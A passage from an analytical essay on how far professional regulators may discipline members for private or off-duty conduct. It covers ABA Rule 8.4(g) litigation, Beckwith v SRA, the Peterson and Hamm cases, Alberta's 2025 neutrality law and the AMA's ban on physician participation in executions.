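Much of what the rule forbids would belong in a narrow code. A lawyer who gropes a trainee at a firm dinner makes it harder for her to do her job, and one who insults a witness's race may damage a client's case. The rule is harder to justify where it covers remarks that affect nobody's work. Rhode supported the rule, telling the ABA Journal that there was enough sexual harassment to justify "largely what is a symbolic statement" (*States split on new ABA Model Rule limiting harassing or discriminatory conduct*). But a lawyer can lose a licence under this rule, and an association can make a symbolic statement without attaching penalties.

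The ABA's ethics committee defended the rule in Formal Opinion 493, issued in 2020. *ABA Issues Formal Opinion on Purpose, Scope, and Application*, a critic's post on the law blog The Volokh Conspiracy, quotes the opinion at length. The committee said that lawyers remain free to express opinions on matters of public concern, and that a remark does not break the rule merely because a listener takes offence. For example, a lawyer could tell a training seminar that Black students would do better at lower-ranked universities than at highly ranked ones that admitted them partly because of race, and that remark, "without more", would not break the rule. But a single derogatory sexual comment to a colleague would break it, even though federal employment law usually requires conduct that is severe or pervasive.

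The critic was not reassured, because the committee had defined harassment to include speech that people reasonably perceive as demeaning, and many listeners would perceive the seminar speaker's view that way. Lawyers who were eventually cleared would still spend months or years defending themselves, and others would keep quiet to avoid the risk.

The constitutional objection relies on two Supreme Court decisions. In *Matal v. Tam* (2017) the Court struck down a ban on registering disparaging trademarks, because giving offence is a viewpoint. In *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018) it declined to treat professionals' speech as a separate category with less protection. The Christian Legal Society argues that a rule against "derogatory or demeaning" words is unconstitutional under those rulings. Gilles replies that lawyers act as arms of the court system, so the state may regulate their speech more closely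 than other people's. This is persuasive when a lawyer is conducting a case, and the Court has accepted some limits on what lawyers tell the press about pending trials. It is less persuasive when a lawyer is speaking at a seminar or a dinner and isn't exercising any power that comes from the courts.

### Pennsylvania's rule and the other states

Pennsylvania started with a draft much closer to a narrow code. That draft, from December 2016, would have let the state discipline a lawyer for discrimination only if the act was unlawful and reflected adversely on fitness to practise. If a court or agency could hear the complaint, the state would have had to wait for its final decision. The version the state's supreme court approved in June 2020 omitted these limits and made it misconduct to "knowingly manifest bias or prejudice" by words or conduct.

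Zachary Greenberg, a lawyer at a free-speech organisation, sued that August because he quoted slurs from court decisions in talks to other lawyers and feared that a listener would complain. In December a federal judge blocked the rule because it let officials decide, "without any concrete standards, who and what offends". Pennsylvania dropped its appeal and rewrote the rule to forbid only knowingly engaging in "conduct constituting harassment or discrimination" in the practice of law.

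The same judge blocked the new version in 2022, but the Third Circuit reversed that decision in *Greenberg v. Lehocky* (2023) because Greenberg had no standing to sue. The law firm Cozen O'Connor's *Third Circuit Upholds Pennsylvania Rule 8.4(g) Prohibiting Harassment and Discrimination* explains that the court read the rule as covering only knowing or intentional harassment or discrimination against a person, and that the state's chief disciplinary counsel had said Greenberg's talks would not violate it. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in April 2024, as Law360's *Zachary Greenberg, Petitioner v. Jerry Lehocky* (2024) records. "Upholds" in the law firm's title overstates the result. The rule survived, but no appeal court decided whether it was constitutional, and one of the judges noted that a lawyer disciplined under it could still challenge it.

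Connecticut has been less successful in keeping such a challenge out of court. Two lawyers who speak on controversial subjects sued in 2021, and in December 2024 a different federal appeal court held that they had standing, according to the Federalist Society's *Litigation Update Cerame v. Slack*. In the ABA Journal's *Lawyers who critique critical race theory may challenge Connecticut's anti-bias ethics rule*, the head of the organisation representing them points out that the state's rule goes beyond intentional harassment and that no Connecticut authority had cleared the lawyers' planned speech. In August 2025 the state was still seeking dismissal, arguing in its *Reply in Further Support of Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025) that federal courts should not interfere with a state's judicial system.

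Gilles, relying on counts from 2023 and 2024, reports that only Vermont and New Mexico have adopted the ABA's text unchanged, and that just under half of the states have an amended version or a similar rule of their own. Idaho's supreme court rejected a version in January 2023 on the ground that it violated free speech. South Dakota's supreme court had earlier said it was not convinced the rule would remedy an identified problem.

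Wisconsin also rejected the model rule in 2023 and kept a shorter rule against harassing someone on the basis of sex in connection with a lawyer's professional activities. The Wisconsin Supreme Court's *In the Matter of Disciplinary Proceedings Against Michael Seung-Hyock Yang* (2026) concerns a lawyer who admitted making sexual advances to two clients he had been appointed to defend in criminal cases, and who had sent one of them explicit messages. Wisconsin was able to bring that case without a rule about demeaning remarks at social events.

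### Lee's case for a general fitness rule

Lee draws a different lesson from the dispute over Rule 8.4(g), arguing that regulators should have a general rule if nobody can draft a specific one that covers the right conduct and withstands challenge. He wants the ABA and every state to restore the 1969 code's clause on conduct that reflects badly on fitness to practise.

The ABA dropped that clause in 1983 after very little debate. A delegate objected that it gave no guidance to a lawyer who wanted to stay out of trouble. The Florida Bar's representative answered that "strange things" sometimes happened, such as lawyers seeking sex in place of fees, and that these were hard to categorize. Florida lost on a voice vote. Seven states kept the clause anyway: Alabama, Colorado, Kansas, Massachusetts, New York, Ohio and Washington.

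Lee studied more than 2,700 disciplinary actions in those states over eight years. Most violations of the fitness clause involved inept lawyering (35%) or financial impropriety (34%), which other rules usually cover. The clause mattered most where it was the only rule the lawyer had broken. Of those cases, 28% involved abusive conduct, including harassment and discrimination, and another 28% involved ordinary crimes. Judging from the percentages, there may have been as few as 29 such cases, so they are weak evidence of how regulators would use the clause nationwide, though they do suggest that Weckstein's worry about beards was exaggerated.

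Lee's leading examples all involve lawyers' conduct at work. An Alabama lawyer photographed a woman who had come to him about a divorce, then offered her money to pose nude. An Ohio lawyer verbally abused his paralegal for more than two years. A New York lawyer took revenge on a client who had dismissed him by helping immigration officers deport the client. A narrow code could cover all three cases, because each lawyer mistreated a client or a colleague. But the old clause does not mention work, so its limits depend on the restraint of whoever enforces it. A version limited to conduct in a professional role would still cover Lee's examples and would rely much less on that restraint.

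### *Beckwith v Solicitors Regulation Authority*

The rules for solicitors in England and Wales were at least as open-ended. The Solicitors Regulation Authority (SRA) required solicitors to act with integrity and to behave in a way that maintained public trust in them and in legal services. It also applied both principles outside work. The High Court's *Beckwith v SRA* (2020) is the leading ruling on how far such principles can reach.

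Ryan Beckwith was a partner at the London firm Freshfields Bruckhaus Deringer. On 1 July 2016 he was drinking in a pub with a group that included a junior solicitor from his department, whom the judgment calls Person A. She had resigned and had a week left at the firm. They shared a taxi to her home, she agreed that he could come in to use the toilet, and a sexual encounter followed. The SRA did not allege that the encounter was without her consent.

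After a nine-day hearing, the Solicitors Disciplinary Tribunal found that Beckwith knew Person A was heavily intoxicated and that her judgment was impaired. It rejected the allegations that she was vulnerable and that he had abused his seniority, and dismissed a separate allegation about an earlier evening. But it called his conduct inappropriate, found that he had broken both principles, fined him £35,000 and ordered him to pay £200,000 of the SRA's costs. Beckwith was married, and suggested that he had fallen below expectations in that respect. The tribunal answered that his marriage was irrelevant to its assessment, which agrees with the ABA's position on adultery.

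Dame Victoria Sharp and Mr Justice Swift allowed Beckwith's appeal. They accepted that integrity requires more than honesty, but held that a tribunal must base any further standard on the regulator's written rules, so that solicitors can predict what it will punish. The relevant rule told solicitors not to take unfair advantage of anyone, in either a professional or a personal capacity. Since the tribunal had found no abuse of Beckwith's position, he had not broken that rule, and saying that he had "fallen below accepted standards" did not identify any other. Much of the result depends on the tribunal's finding that a person who was heavily intoxicated, with impaired judgment, was not vulnerable. Some readers will find that hard to understand, but the appeal did not reopen it.

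The judges treated public trust in the same way, holding that conduct may be wrong, or even disgraceful for the person concerned, without damaging trust in solicitors as a profession. The tribunal had not explained how Beckwith had harmed any reputation but his own. This test is stricter than the one Lord Clyde stated for doctors in 1999, under which private conduct can count as professional misconduct simply because it is disgraceful enough. The two tests can coexist, since the judges warned against applying a principle from one profession's statutory scheme to another's.

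Having overturned the findings, the court quashed the fine and set aside the costs order. It also described the SRA's total costs claim of nearly £344,000 as "alarming", given that the facts were simple and one of the two allegations had failed. Beckwith still had to pay his own costs for the tribunal hearing.

### The test in paragraph 54

A regulator may punish off-duty conduct only if it is linked to professional work, and lawyers often call this link a "nexus". Under paragraph 54 of the judgment, the integrity principle can apply to private conduct only if the conduct "realistically touches on" the solicitor's practice, and the public trust principle only if it realistically touches on the standing of the profession. In either case, the conduct must also engage, in a demonstrably relevant way, a standard that the rules state or necessarily imply.

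The judges thought this struck a fair balance with the right to respect for private life under the European Convention on Human Rights. They warned regulators that "popular outcry is not proof" that a matter falls within their remit. A careful survey like the GMC's is better evidence than an outcry, but on the reasoning in *Beckwith*, a survey that recorded only disapproval would not be enough.

The judges said that the SRA's rules cannot go beyond what is necessary to regulate professional conduct and fitness to practise and to maintain discipline within the profession. They anticipated that a regulator might try to get round the judgment by writing more rules about private life.

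### English law since *Beckwith*

The judgment contradicted what the SRA had been telling solicitors. The day before, according to the Law Gazette, its chief executive had told a conference that anything bringing the profession into disrepute is the SRA's business. In the Law Gazette, Gregory Treverton-Jones, a barrister and co-author of a standard handbook on solicitors' discipline, welcomed the ruling and said it is not generally a regulator's job to pry into private lives. The SRA decided not to appeal, according to 3PB Barristers' *Beckwith v Solicitors Regulation Authority regulator oversteps the mark*.

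The court decided *Beckwith* under rules that the SRA had replaced in 2019, but the new rules contain equivalent principles, which *How private is a private life?* in Solicitors Journal matches to the old ones. The law firm Kingsley Napley observed that the court's reasoning also affects cases that don't involve sex. In its 2022 guidance on sexual misconduct, the SRA still covered conduct outside work, but treated closeness to professional practice as a reason to take a case more seriously.

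The ruling probably excluded fewer cases than the headlines implied. Legal Futures' *Beckwith ruling "failed to deliver clarity" on lawyers' private lives* reports that the SRA had about 140 open cases of sexual harassment and misconduct. The vast majority were between colleagues, and more than half of the events took place in a firm's office, on its computer system or by its email. Those cases have an obvious link to work. The headline's complaint is also fair, because the judges declined to list what is permitted and left each case to its facts. To know whether a drunken evening with a colleague could end in a tribunal, a solicitor has to predict whether someone will later find an abuse of position.

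The High Court was similarly reluctant to assume a link in its October 2026 ruling on the transplant surgeon, though that case concerned only temporary restrictions.

### What the standing of the profession lets back in

The American and English tests give the same results for adultery and fraud but differ on other conduct. The table's entries for conduct that neither the ABA nor the High Court discussed are predictions.

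| Conduct | ABA Model Rule 8.4 | *Beckwith* |
|---|---|---|
| Adultery | Outside 8.4(b) | Outside, unless it involves an abuse of position |
| Fraud in a private business | Inside | Inside, because integrity includes honesty |
| A violent crime with no link to work | Inside, because the comment lists violence | Probably inside if serious, through the standing of the profession |
| One derogatory sexual remark to a colleague at a firm's party | Inside, where a state has adopted 8.4(g) | Uncertain: the judges spoke of "seriously abusive conduct" |
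| A lawful but offensive post from a private account | Outside 8.4(g) if unrelated to practice | Uncertain |

Under Rule 8.4(b), a regulator has to show that a lawyer committed a crime and that the crime reveals a defect relevant to legal work. The rule does not mention the profession's standing, and public shock makes no difference. This is its main advantage over the English test, but the advantage shrinks if regulators may assume that every violent act reveals such a defect.

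The ABA also appeals to the profession's standing in its comment on Rule 8.4(g), which says that discrimination and harassment undermine confidence in the legal profession. Formal Opinion 493, which Todd (2024) quotes in *Discrimination & Harassment*, says that such conduct "engenders skepticism and distrust" of people charged with ensuring justice. A lawyer who insults a witness could plausibly have that effect, but members of the public will rarely hear what a lawyer said at a bar association dinner. The rule does not require a regulator to show that anyone lost confidence.

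In England, public trust is half of the test. A regulator that cannot connect private conduct with a solicitor's work can still argue that the conduct harms the profession, provided it can point to a written or implied standard. How much private conduct a regulator can reach this way depends on how freely judges find implied standards. In *Beckwith* the SRA proposed that the public expects senior lawyers to treat junior ones with respect, and the judges accepted this as a reasonable reading of the rule on unfair advantage. Few people would object to that standard, but a less cautious court could derive others from the same few words, including one against insulting people online.

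The D.C. Bar's rule is narrower on bias. Offensive or harassing conduct, including words that show prejudice, is a violation only if it seriously interferes with the administration of justice. A regulator must therefore prove an effect on a case or a court, which people can check without agreeing on whether the remark was immoral. But a lawyer who humiliates a trainee in private may escape discipline unless the rule also counts harm to the people a lawyer works with.

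## Off-duty opinions in Canada and Alberta's 2025 law

*Beckwith* left unclear what an English regulator may do about a lawful but offensive post from a private account. Canadian regulators have acted against members over such public statements, most prominently a psychologist in Ontario and a nurse in British Columbia. Alberta has since passed a law that removes most off-duty speech from regulators' authority.

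### Jordan Peterson's coaching order

In 1999 Jordan Peterson registered with the College of Psychologists of Ontario, which regulates the province's psychologists. He stopped seeing patients in 2017 and became far better known as an author and podcaster, but he kept his registration. In 2020 a committee of the college responded to complaints by advising him to express his opinions in a respectful tone, but made no order against him.

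More complaints followed in 2022. Justice Schabas (2023) lists the statements at issue in *Peterson v. College of Psychologists of Ontario*. On Twitter, where he identified himself as a clinical psychologist, Peterson called a city councillor an "appalling self-righteous moralizing thing", wrote that a plus-size model on a magazine cover was not beautiful, and said the doctor who had operated on the transgender actor Elliot Page was criminal. On Joe Rogan's podcast, he called a former client "vindictive" and the client's complaint a "pack of lies". In another tweet, he told someone worried about overpopulation that they were free to leave. The committee took no action over that tweet because people could read it as a joke.

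The committee asked Peterson to agree to coaching. He refused, saying that his editors, his family and a wide network of thinkers already advised him on his tone. The committee replied that none of them was independent. In November 2022 it ordered him to complete a coaching programme on professionalism in public statements, at his own expense. If he did not satisfy the coach, the college could charge him with misconduct.

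Peterson argued in court that these were off-duty opinions. He cited a passage in the college's code under which personal behaviour concerns the profession only if it undermines public trust in psychology as a whole or raises questions about the psychologist's ability to do the work. In August 2023 the court upheld the order. Schabas answered that Peterson had spoken to huge audiences and that the code expressly forbids degrading comments in public statements. He added that Peterson had told the college he was "still practicing" in a broader way and helping millions of people, so he could not claim a psychologist's authority while disowning the responsibilities.

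The second answer is a good one against Peterson because it uses his own words. The first is much broader, since it would apply to any psychologist with an audience, including one who never mentions psychology. The 2020 committee had taken that view too, saying that psychologists should be respectful whether or not they identify themselves as psychologists.

The judges asked whether the committee had reasonably balanced its duties against freedom of expression, which the Canadian Charter of Rights and Freedoms protects, and they deferred to it as an expert body. They did not decide for themselves whether the tweets had harmed anyone's trust in psychology. The committee itself said only that the statements "may" be degrading and might cause harm, and it rated the risk to the public as moderate. Its order was not a finding of misconduct, because a screening committee refers serious cases to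 a hearing and does not try them. The court thought coaching would have minimal effect on Peterson's speech, though it acknowledged that the order would appear on his public record.

Deference makes sense when the question is whether a therapist mishandled a patient. It is harder to see how training in psychology helps someone judge whether an insult to a swimsuit model is degrading. Even a narrow code could cover the remark about the former client. People tell psychologists things they tell nobody else, and someone who hears a psychologist ridicule a client's complaint on a popular podcast has reason to confide less and to hesitate before complaining. But the committee weighed the statements cumulatively, so it is unclear whether it would have ordered coaching for that remark alone.

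The Supreme Court of Canada refused to hear an appeal in 2024, which left the order in place. The refusal does not mean the Court endorsed the lower court's reasoning.

### Amy Hamm and the word "nurse"

Amy Hamm had worked as a nurse in the Vancouver area for about 13 years and trained other nurses in a psychiatric unit. In September 2020 she co-sponsored a billboard declaring love for J. K. Rowling, the novelist, who had spoken in favour of female-only spaces. Two people then complained to the British Columbia College of Nurses and Midwives (BCCNM), according to *The case of Amy Hamm* by the Justice Centre for Constitutional Freedoms. The Justice Centre funds Hamm's lawyers, so its account is not independent. In her court petition, which the Justice Centre (2025) published, Hamm adds that no patient has ever complained about her.

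The college charged her with making discriminatory and derogatory statements about transgender people between July 2018 and March 2021 while identifying herself as a nurse or nurse educator. It began with more than 300 pages of her articles, posts and interviews, which it later narrowed to 22 sets. In March 2025, after a 21-day hearing, a disciplinary panel found her guilty of unprofessional conduct based on six of the 22, according to BCCNM's *Decision of the Discipline Committee Hearing Panel on Penalty, Costs and Publication*. Hamm counts the same material as four publications.

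The panel treated a statement as misconduct only if it was discriminatory or derogatory and was connected to nursing. Hamm made that connection when she called herself a nurse or nurse educator, as she had in the biographical notes to her articles. The Justice Centre for Constitutional Freedoms reports that the panel did not find misconduct in personal social media posts where she had not mentioned her job.

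The panel found that, in the statements it punished, she had challenged the existence of transgender women and argued against legal protections for them, in a way that seemed designed to provoke hostility and contempt. It accepted that she sincerely believed those protections harm women and children. It also said a nurse could express such views without denigrating anyone.

| | College's request | Hamm's proposal | Panel's order |
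|---|---|---|---|
| Suspension | Three months | 10 to 14 days | One month, starting when she returns to nursing |
| Costs | $163,053 | $40,115 | $93,639.80, payable over two years |

The panel chose a one-month suspension partly because two teachers had received the same penalty for public statements about homosexuality. It reduced the legal costs the college could recover by a fifth because the college had proved only part of its case. It also put the suspension and the costs on hold until her appeal is over.

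Hamm's employer, a public health authority, dismissed her two weeks after the panel's finding. The panel said there was too little evidence that the finding had caused the dismissal. Either way, losing the job was worse for her than a month's suspension would have been. She has filed a separate human rights complaint against the employer, alleging discrimination based on political belief.

The Supreme Court of British Columbia scheduled her appeal for 10, 12 and 13 November 2026 and let four organisations, including the province's regulator of doctors, make arguments. Larsen (2026) reported from the first day of the hearing in *Fired nurse raises question of trans discrimination versus sex-based rights*. Woods (2026) wrote in *What’s at Stake in a BC Court Case Involving Anti-Trans Statements* that by the following week the case had become a "flashpoint" for anti-trans organisers in Canada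 and abroad. The court appears not to have ruled yet.

### What a job title adds to an opinion

As a practical reason for punishing Hamm, the panel said that transgender people who read a nurse's hostile statements may avoid health care. No transgender person testified to this, and the panel relied on expert witnesses and a survey of transgender young people in Canada. Many respondents had avoided care they needed because of earlier bad experiences or fear of what people in the health system would say or do. The survey is good evidence that fear of staff keeps patients away, but weaker evidence that a nurse's article does.

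The college also submitted that Hamm's employer had needed to make arrangements in case a patient did not want her as a nurse, and that she had acknowledged this. A narrow code could take this more direct effect on her work into account. But the effect has little to do with whether she wrote "nurse" under an article, since a patient who recognised her from the billboard might also ask for someone else.

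The same is true of prejudice. If Hamm's statements showed that she would treat transgender patients badly, they showed it whether or not she mentioned her job. A panel worried about her conduct on the ward would therefore have had reason to consider all 22 sets of statements. This panel considered only those in which she used her title, so it was mainly protecting the reputation of nursing, which she had used to give her opinions weight. Its nexus requirement is better understood as a version of the appeal to the profession's standing than as a test of professional merit.

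People can at least follow this version. A nurse who wants to campaign on a divisive subject can keep her job out of it, but she can't know where to stop under a rule against bringing the profession into disrepute. Hamm did remove her title from her articles at her employer's request, and the college accepted that she no longer linked her views to nursing. She suggested that a request from the college might have made the hearing unnecessary. The panel called this speculative, which it was, but a letter would have taken little effort compared with a 21-day hearing. Such cases also move slowly. The college cited another nurse, Sean Taylor, in September 2022 over statements he had made in 2020, and issued its order more than three years later (BCCNM, 2026).

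A title matters in a different way when the speaker makes claims about the profession's own subject. Schabas discusses two Ontario nurses who spoke publicly against masks and vaccines during the COVID-19 pandemic and told their audiences that they were nurses. Their regulator cautioned them and ordered remedial education, and a court upheld this in 2022, partly because the public might act on false information. Listeners had more reason to believe a nurse about vaccines than to believe a stranger. A defender of a narrow code can accept the court's decision because accuracy about health is part of a nurse's skill. The panel in Hamm's case was mostly concerned with contempt, a subject on which nurses have no special authority.

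Hamm argued that a heavy penalty might increase distrust of regulators among the large part of the public that shares her views, and the panel did not fully answer this. If a regulator counts the trust that transgender patients lose, it needs a reason to discount the trust that other patients lose when it punishes her. The panel's likely reason is that transgender people already face barriers to care, so losing confidence harms them more. That is a serious reason, but it requires a judgment about whose trust matters most, which surveys alone won't settle.

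### What Alberta's Act forbids

Alberta's government introduced Bill 13, the Regulated Professions Neutrality Act, on 20 November 2025, and it received royal assent on 11 December. The act overrides the other statutes that govern regulators. The Government of Alberta's *Protecting freedom of expression for regulated professionals* describes four main changes, which concern off-duty speech, compulsory training, neutrality and court review.

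Regulators may not discipline a member for expressive conduct outside work, with narrow exceptions. Conduct is expressive if it conveys or attempts to convey meaning, but physical violence and damage to property do not count. The bill defines practice to include a member's dealings with the regulator and some dealings with clients and fellow professionals, so these do not count as outside work (Legislative Assembly of Alberta, 2025).

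The Government of Alberta's *Regulated Professions Neutrality Act* (2025) gives the fuller list of exceptions. A regulator may still punish off-duty expression that involves:

- a threat of physical violence
- misuse of the member's professional position with intent to harm an identifiable person
- a criminal conviction for the expression
- breaches of professional boundaries or sexual misconduct involving clients, patients, students or people close to them, and sexual misconduct involving minors or people the member meets through work
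- sexual or improper communication with minors or secondary school students
- sexual images meant for minors or secondary school students, or shared on platforms that are not restricted to adults

These exceptions apply to a profession only if the legislature writes them into the law governing it, as it has for doctors, lawyers, teachers and many others. Canadian HR Reporter's *Sweeping new ‘neutrality’ law aims to protect free speech, curb DEI initiatives* describes this structure as one of the deepest concerns of a critic named Rossall. In the occupations left out, regulators cannot discipline any off-duty expression. One of those occupations is early childhood education, which the education ministry regulates, according to the Government of Alberta's *Regulated Professions Neutrality Act* (2026). On the government's own summary, then, the ministry could not discipline a nursery worker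 for an off-duty threat of violence, although the police could still charge the worker and the nursery could dismiss them.

Regulators may require training only in professional competence and ethics, not in cultural competency, unconscious bias, or diversity, equity and inclusion. They may require other training on political, historical, social or cultural issues only if it relates directly to a matter of competence or ethics, is necessary for teaching that matter effectively, and is not intended to dictate which opinions are acceptable.

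The neutrality duty covers race, religion, sex, sexual orientation, gender identity, political belief and several other characteristics. A regulator may not assign people value, blame, or a privileged or disadvantaged status because of these characteristics. It also may not treat people better or worse on those grounds to achieve diversity, equity and inclusion.

Under the last change, when a regulator's decision raises a question about the Act, the Charter or the Alberta Bill of Rights, a court must decide that question itself, without deferring to the regulator. This reverses the approach used to decide Peterson's case.

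| Start date | Occupations |
|---|---|
| 1 September 2026 | Most, including lawyers, estate agents and the skilled trades |
| 4 January 2027 | Teachers and teacher leaders |
| 10 August 2027 | Health professions, including doctors, nurses and psychologists |
| When the Professional Governance Act comes into force for each | Engineers, architects, accountants, vets and others |

### The government and its critics

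Premier Danielle Smith said she had heard from nurses, doctors and teachers who had faced punishment or threats to their licences over off-duty comments on social media, at protests or at city council meetings (Global News). The justice minister, Mickey Amery, said Albertans must be able to speak "without fear of losing their job or being punished" (Mason, 2025, *Critics say regulatory bodies handcuffed by bill*).

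The Act does not deliver the first half of that promise, because it binds regulators but not employers. An Alberta hospital could still dismiss a nurse in Hamm's position. Supporters tend to blur the distinction between professional discipline and dismissal by an employer. The Western Standard's *Alberta's Bill 13* criticizes the firing of a British Columbia teacher over remarks about a former residential school for Indigenous children, but a law on professional discipline would not by itself have saved the teacher's job.

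The same article makes a better argument, which is that regulators exist solely to enforce standards of competence and ethics, and that professionals should be free to identify themselves as doctors or nurses when they speak in public. The claim about regulators is close to the case for a narrow code, but the word "ethics" can also support a broader one, since the Ontario college regarded its rule against degrading comments as a matter of ethics.

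Among the critics, *An Urgent Call to the Legislature* (2025), a letter about nursing to members of the assembly, warned that the bill threatened safe care and nurses' ability to meet the needs of all Albertans. If a regulator cannot require nurses to learn about the patients they find hardest to understand, nurses may treat those patients less well. *Regulated Professions Neutrality Act (RPNA)*, from the health workers' union HSAA, calls the limits on discipline a significant departure from traditional principles. A column on the Canadian legal site Slaw (2026) treats the ban on punishing off-duty expression as the Act's major flaw and focuses on what it means for lawyers.

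Critics of the training rule are right that some courses about culture could improve a practitioner's work. A doctor who doesn't know how a rash looks on dark skin may miss a diagnosis, and a nurse who misunderstands a patient's beliefs about medicine may fail to persuade the patient to take it. The three tests seem to allow such teaching if the regulator ties it to clinical skill. But regulators lose the power to require a course called cultural competency, however useful it is. Whether such courses make anyone better at the job is an empirical question, and the legislature has answered it in advance for every profession.

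The critics' argument about trust is the one Hamm's panel accepted, and it has the same gap in its evidence. It is most persuasive where patients cannot choose who treats them, as in an emergency ward or a small town with one clinic.

### Peterson and Hamm under the Alberta rules

If the Act had been in force in British Columbia, it would probably have protected all of Hamm's statements. She made them outside work, threatened nobody, and has no conviction for them. The exception for misuse of a professional position requires an intent to harm an identifiable person, and the panel described her statements as general and not targeting specific individuals. The word "nurse" in her biography would have made no difference. Nurses in Alberta will not have this protection until August 2027.

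Peterson's case is less straightforward. It would not matter that he had no patients, because the bill protects people who no longer practise and even former members, according to the law firm Miller Thomson. Several of his targets were identifiable, but he insulted them much as any angry commentator might, and it would be difficult to show that he had misused his position as a psychologist to harm them. The remark about the former client comes closest to an exception, because an Alberta college could argue that he had breached a professional boundary or used what he knew as a therapist to injure someone. He might reply that he was defending himself against a false accusation.

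A regulator might also argue that coaching is not a sanction, because the Ontario court held that it was a remedy, not a punishment. The coaching might then have to meet the limits on compulsory training, including the ban on dictating acceptable opinions. The Ontario court read the committee's order as aimed at Peterson's degrading language, not his views. An Alberta court would have to decide for itself whether such an order really separated language from views, which is hard to do with a remark such as the one about Elliot Page's surgeon.

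### Whether the Act creates a narrow code

For political opinions, the Act and a narrow code mostly lead to the same result. But the test under a narrow code is whether conduct counts against professional merit, while the test under the Act is whether it was expressive and off duty, so the results sometimes differ.

The Act protects off-duty speech but leaves regulators' power over most of private life unchanged. It would protect a surgeon who posts insults at weekends, but it does not stop a medical regulator from disciplining a surgeon for adultery, because adultery is not ordinarily an attempt to convey meaning.

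The Act also protects some speech that a narrow code would punish. A nurse who tells strangers online, while off duty, that a vaccine is poison shows poor knowledge of her own field, but she does not intend to harm an identifiable person and has probably committed no crime. Lying is also a form of expression, so an accountant who makes false claims about an investment at a dinner party may be safe from the regulator unless a court convicts, even though honesty with money is what clients most need from an accountant. Some of these cases may still count as professional practice, depending on how courts read the definition.

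Supporters could defend the crude line by arguing that regulators would abuse a more accurate one, as American medical societies abused the consultation clause. A regulator with power over "misleading" opinions might punish dissenters who turn out to be right. That fear is reasonable, but it supports strict review by courts, which the Act already provides, at least as well as it supports a ban.

The exceptions also involve moral judgments. A regulator may punish a member for any expression that leads to a conviction, even if the offence is unrelated to the member's work, whereas American regulators may punish a lawyer for a crime only if it reflects on the lawyer's fitness to practise. Once the exceptions apply to engineers, a regulator may also punish an engineer who posts lawful sexual images of herself on a website open to all ages, but not one who posts racial abuse there. People who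 are more troubled by the abuse than by the images will not think the legislature has stayed neutral.

The neutrality duty takes a side more openly. Some people consider it fair repair for a profession that once excluded a group to favour its members now, for example by reserving places for them. Others consider this discrimination. The Act forbids it. Defenders can fairly answer that the Act only requires regulators to abstain and leaves practitioners free to argue for such measures, which makes it milder than a code that punishes dissent. But the legislature still chose between two contested policies when it banned one and left the other in place.

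The duty could restrict how a regulator reasons about harm. Hamm's panel treated her conduct as more serious because she had repeatedly targeted a "vulnerable and marginalized group". An Alberta regulator may still punish an on-duty insult to a transgender patient. But if it described transgender people that way in its decision, it might face an appeal on the ground that it had assigned people a disadvantaged status because of their gender identity.

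## Doctors at executions and in assisted dying

A doctor who inserts the needle at an execution is using medical skill, and so is a doctor who prescribes a fatal dose to a dying patient. Neither act is private, so the line between work and private life doesn't settle whether a code may forbid them. A code limited to professional malpractice covers these acts only if they reflect badly on someone as a doctor, and people who agree on the medical facts disagree about whether they do.

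### What the execution rule forbids

The American Medical Association's *Capital Punishment*, the part of its code on executions, treats a doctor's opinion of the death penalty as "the personal moral decision of the individual". But it forbids doctors to participate in a lawful execution, on the ground that the profession is dedicated to preserving life when there is hope of doing so. Participation means directly causing the death, helping or supervising someone else who causes it, or doing anything that could automatically start the execution.

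| A doctor may not | A doctor may |
|---|---|
| Choose injection sites, start intravenous lines, or prepare or supervise the drugs | Certify death after someone else has declared the prisoner dead |
| Monitor vital signs, even remotely | Witness the execution in a wholly non-professional capacity |
| Give tranquillisers as part of the execution procedure | Give tranquillisers beforehand to a prisoner who asks for them |
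| Determine whether a prisoner is mentally competent to be executed | Testify about diagnoses that bear on competence |
| Treat an incompetent prisoner to restore competence, unless the state has commuted the sentence | Relieve an incompetent prisoner's extreme suffering from psychosis or another illness |

A doctor may need the same skill for the acts in both columns. Giving a sedative counts as care if a frightened prisoner requests it, but as participation if it is a step in the execution protocol. The rule also covers quite remote contributions, such as technical advice to the execution team.

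### Medicine's purpose or the wrongness of executions

On the professional reading of this rule, killing is incompatible with medicine, whether or not the person deserves to die. The American Medical Association's *AMA to Supreme Court* describes a brief that cited the Hippocratic Oath's refusal to give a lethal drug. Black and Sade (2007), in *Lethal Injection and Physicians*, argue that medical ethics binds doctors whenever they use medical knowledge, even if they are not practising medicine. Someone who supports capital punishment can therefore accept the ban and want someone who is not a doctor to carry out the execution.

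On the moral reading, the ban depends on a view of the death penalty. Robert Veatch holds that if a society is right to execute criminals, it may have some doctors take part, and if executing them is wrong, nobody should take part. A 2023 Lancet editorial came close to combining the two readings. According to the Death Penalty Information Center's *The Lancet Editorial Physician Involvement in Executions Violates Medical Ethics*, the editorial said that participation betrays the foundation of a doctor's role and that medical associations should also oppose capital punishment itself.

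The law professor Litton (2013) argues in *Physician Participation in Executions, the Morality of Capital Punishment* that whether doctors should take part in executions can't be separated from whether capital punishment is moral. Medicine exists to relieve suffering as well as to heal, the purpose that opponents of participation often cite. An orthopaedic surgeon, for example, gives an anaesthetic before setting a broken bone, though the anaesthetic heals nothing. At an execution, relieving suffering conflicts with preserving life, and examining the purposes of medicine won't show which should prevail.

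Doctors also use their skills on some people for the benefit of others. A researcher may take a biopsy that does the volunteer no good, and a forensic psychiatrist may examine a defendant and give evidence that damages the defence. Most people accept this because they value medical knowledge and fair trials. If the value of a practice helps to justify a doctor's part in it, then whether doctors may take part in executions depends partly on the value of capital punishment, which the AMA's rule sets aside.

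The AMA distinguishes withdrawing life support from executions partly by the primary cause of death, which it says is disease in the first case and the injection in the second. Litton responds with an example of two patients who have the same disease and depend on the same kind of machine. One patient's doctor turns the machine off at the patient's request, while a malicious doctor turns off the other's without consent. The physical causes are the same, yet most people would blame the disease for the first death and the doctor for the second. They can make this distinction only because they have already decided which doctor acted wrongly.

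Litton only partly agrees with Veatch. If the death penalty is unjust, a doctor who assists shares in the wrong, even if the execution would have gone ahead without them, just as someone who lends a robber a gun is an accomplice whether or not the robber needed it. But the doctor may still have a good enough reason to help. Litton compares this doctor to a gynaecologist who reconstructs a hymen for a woman whose relatives might otherwise kill her. The operation serves an unjust custom, but the gynaecologist may be right to perform it.

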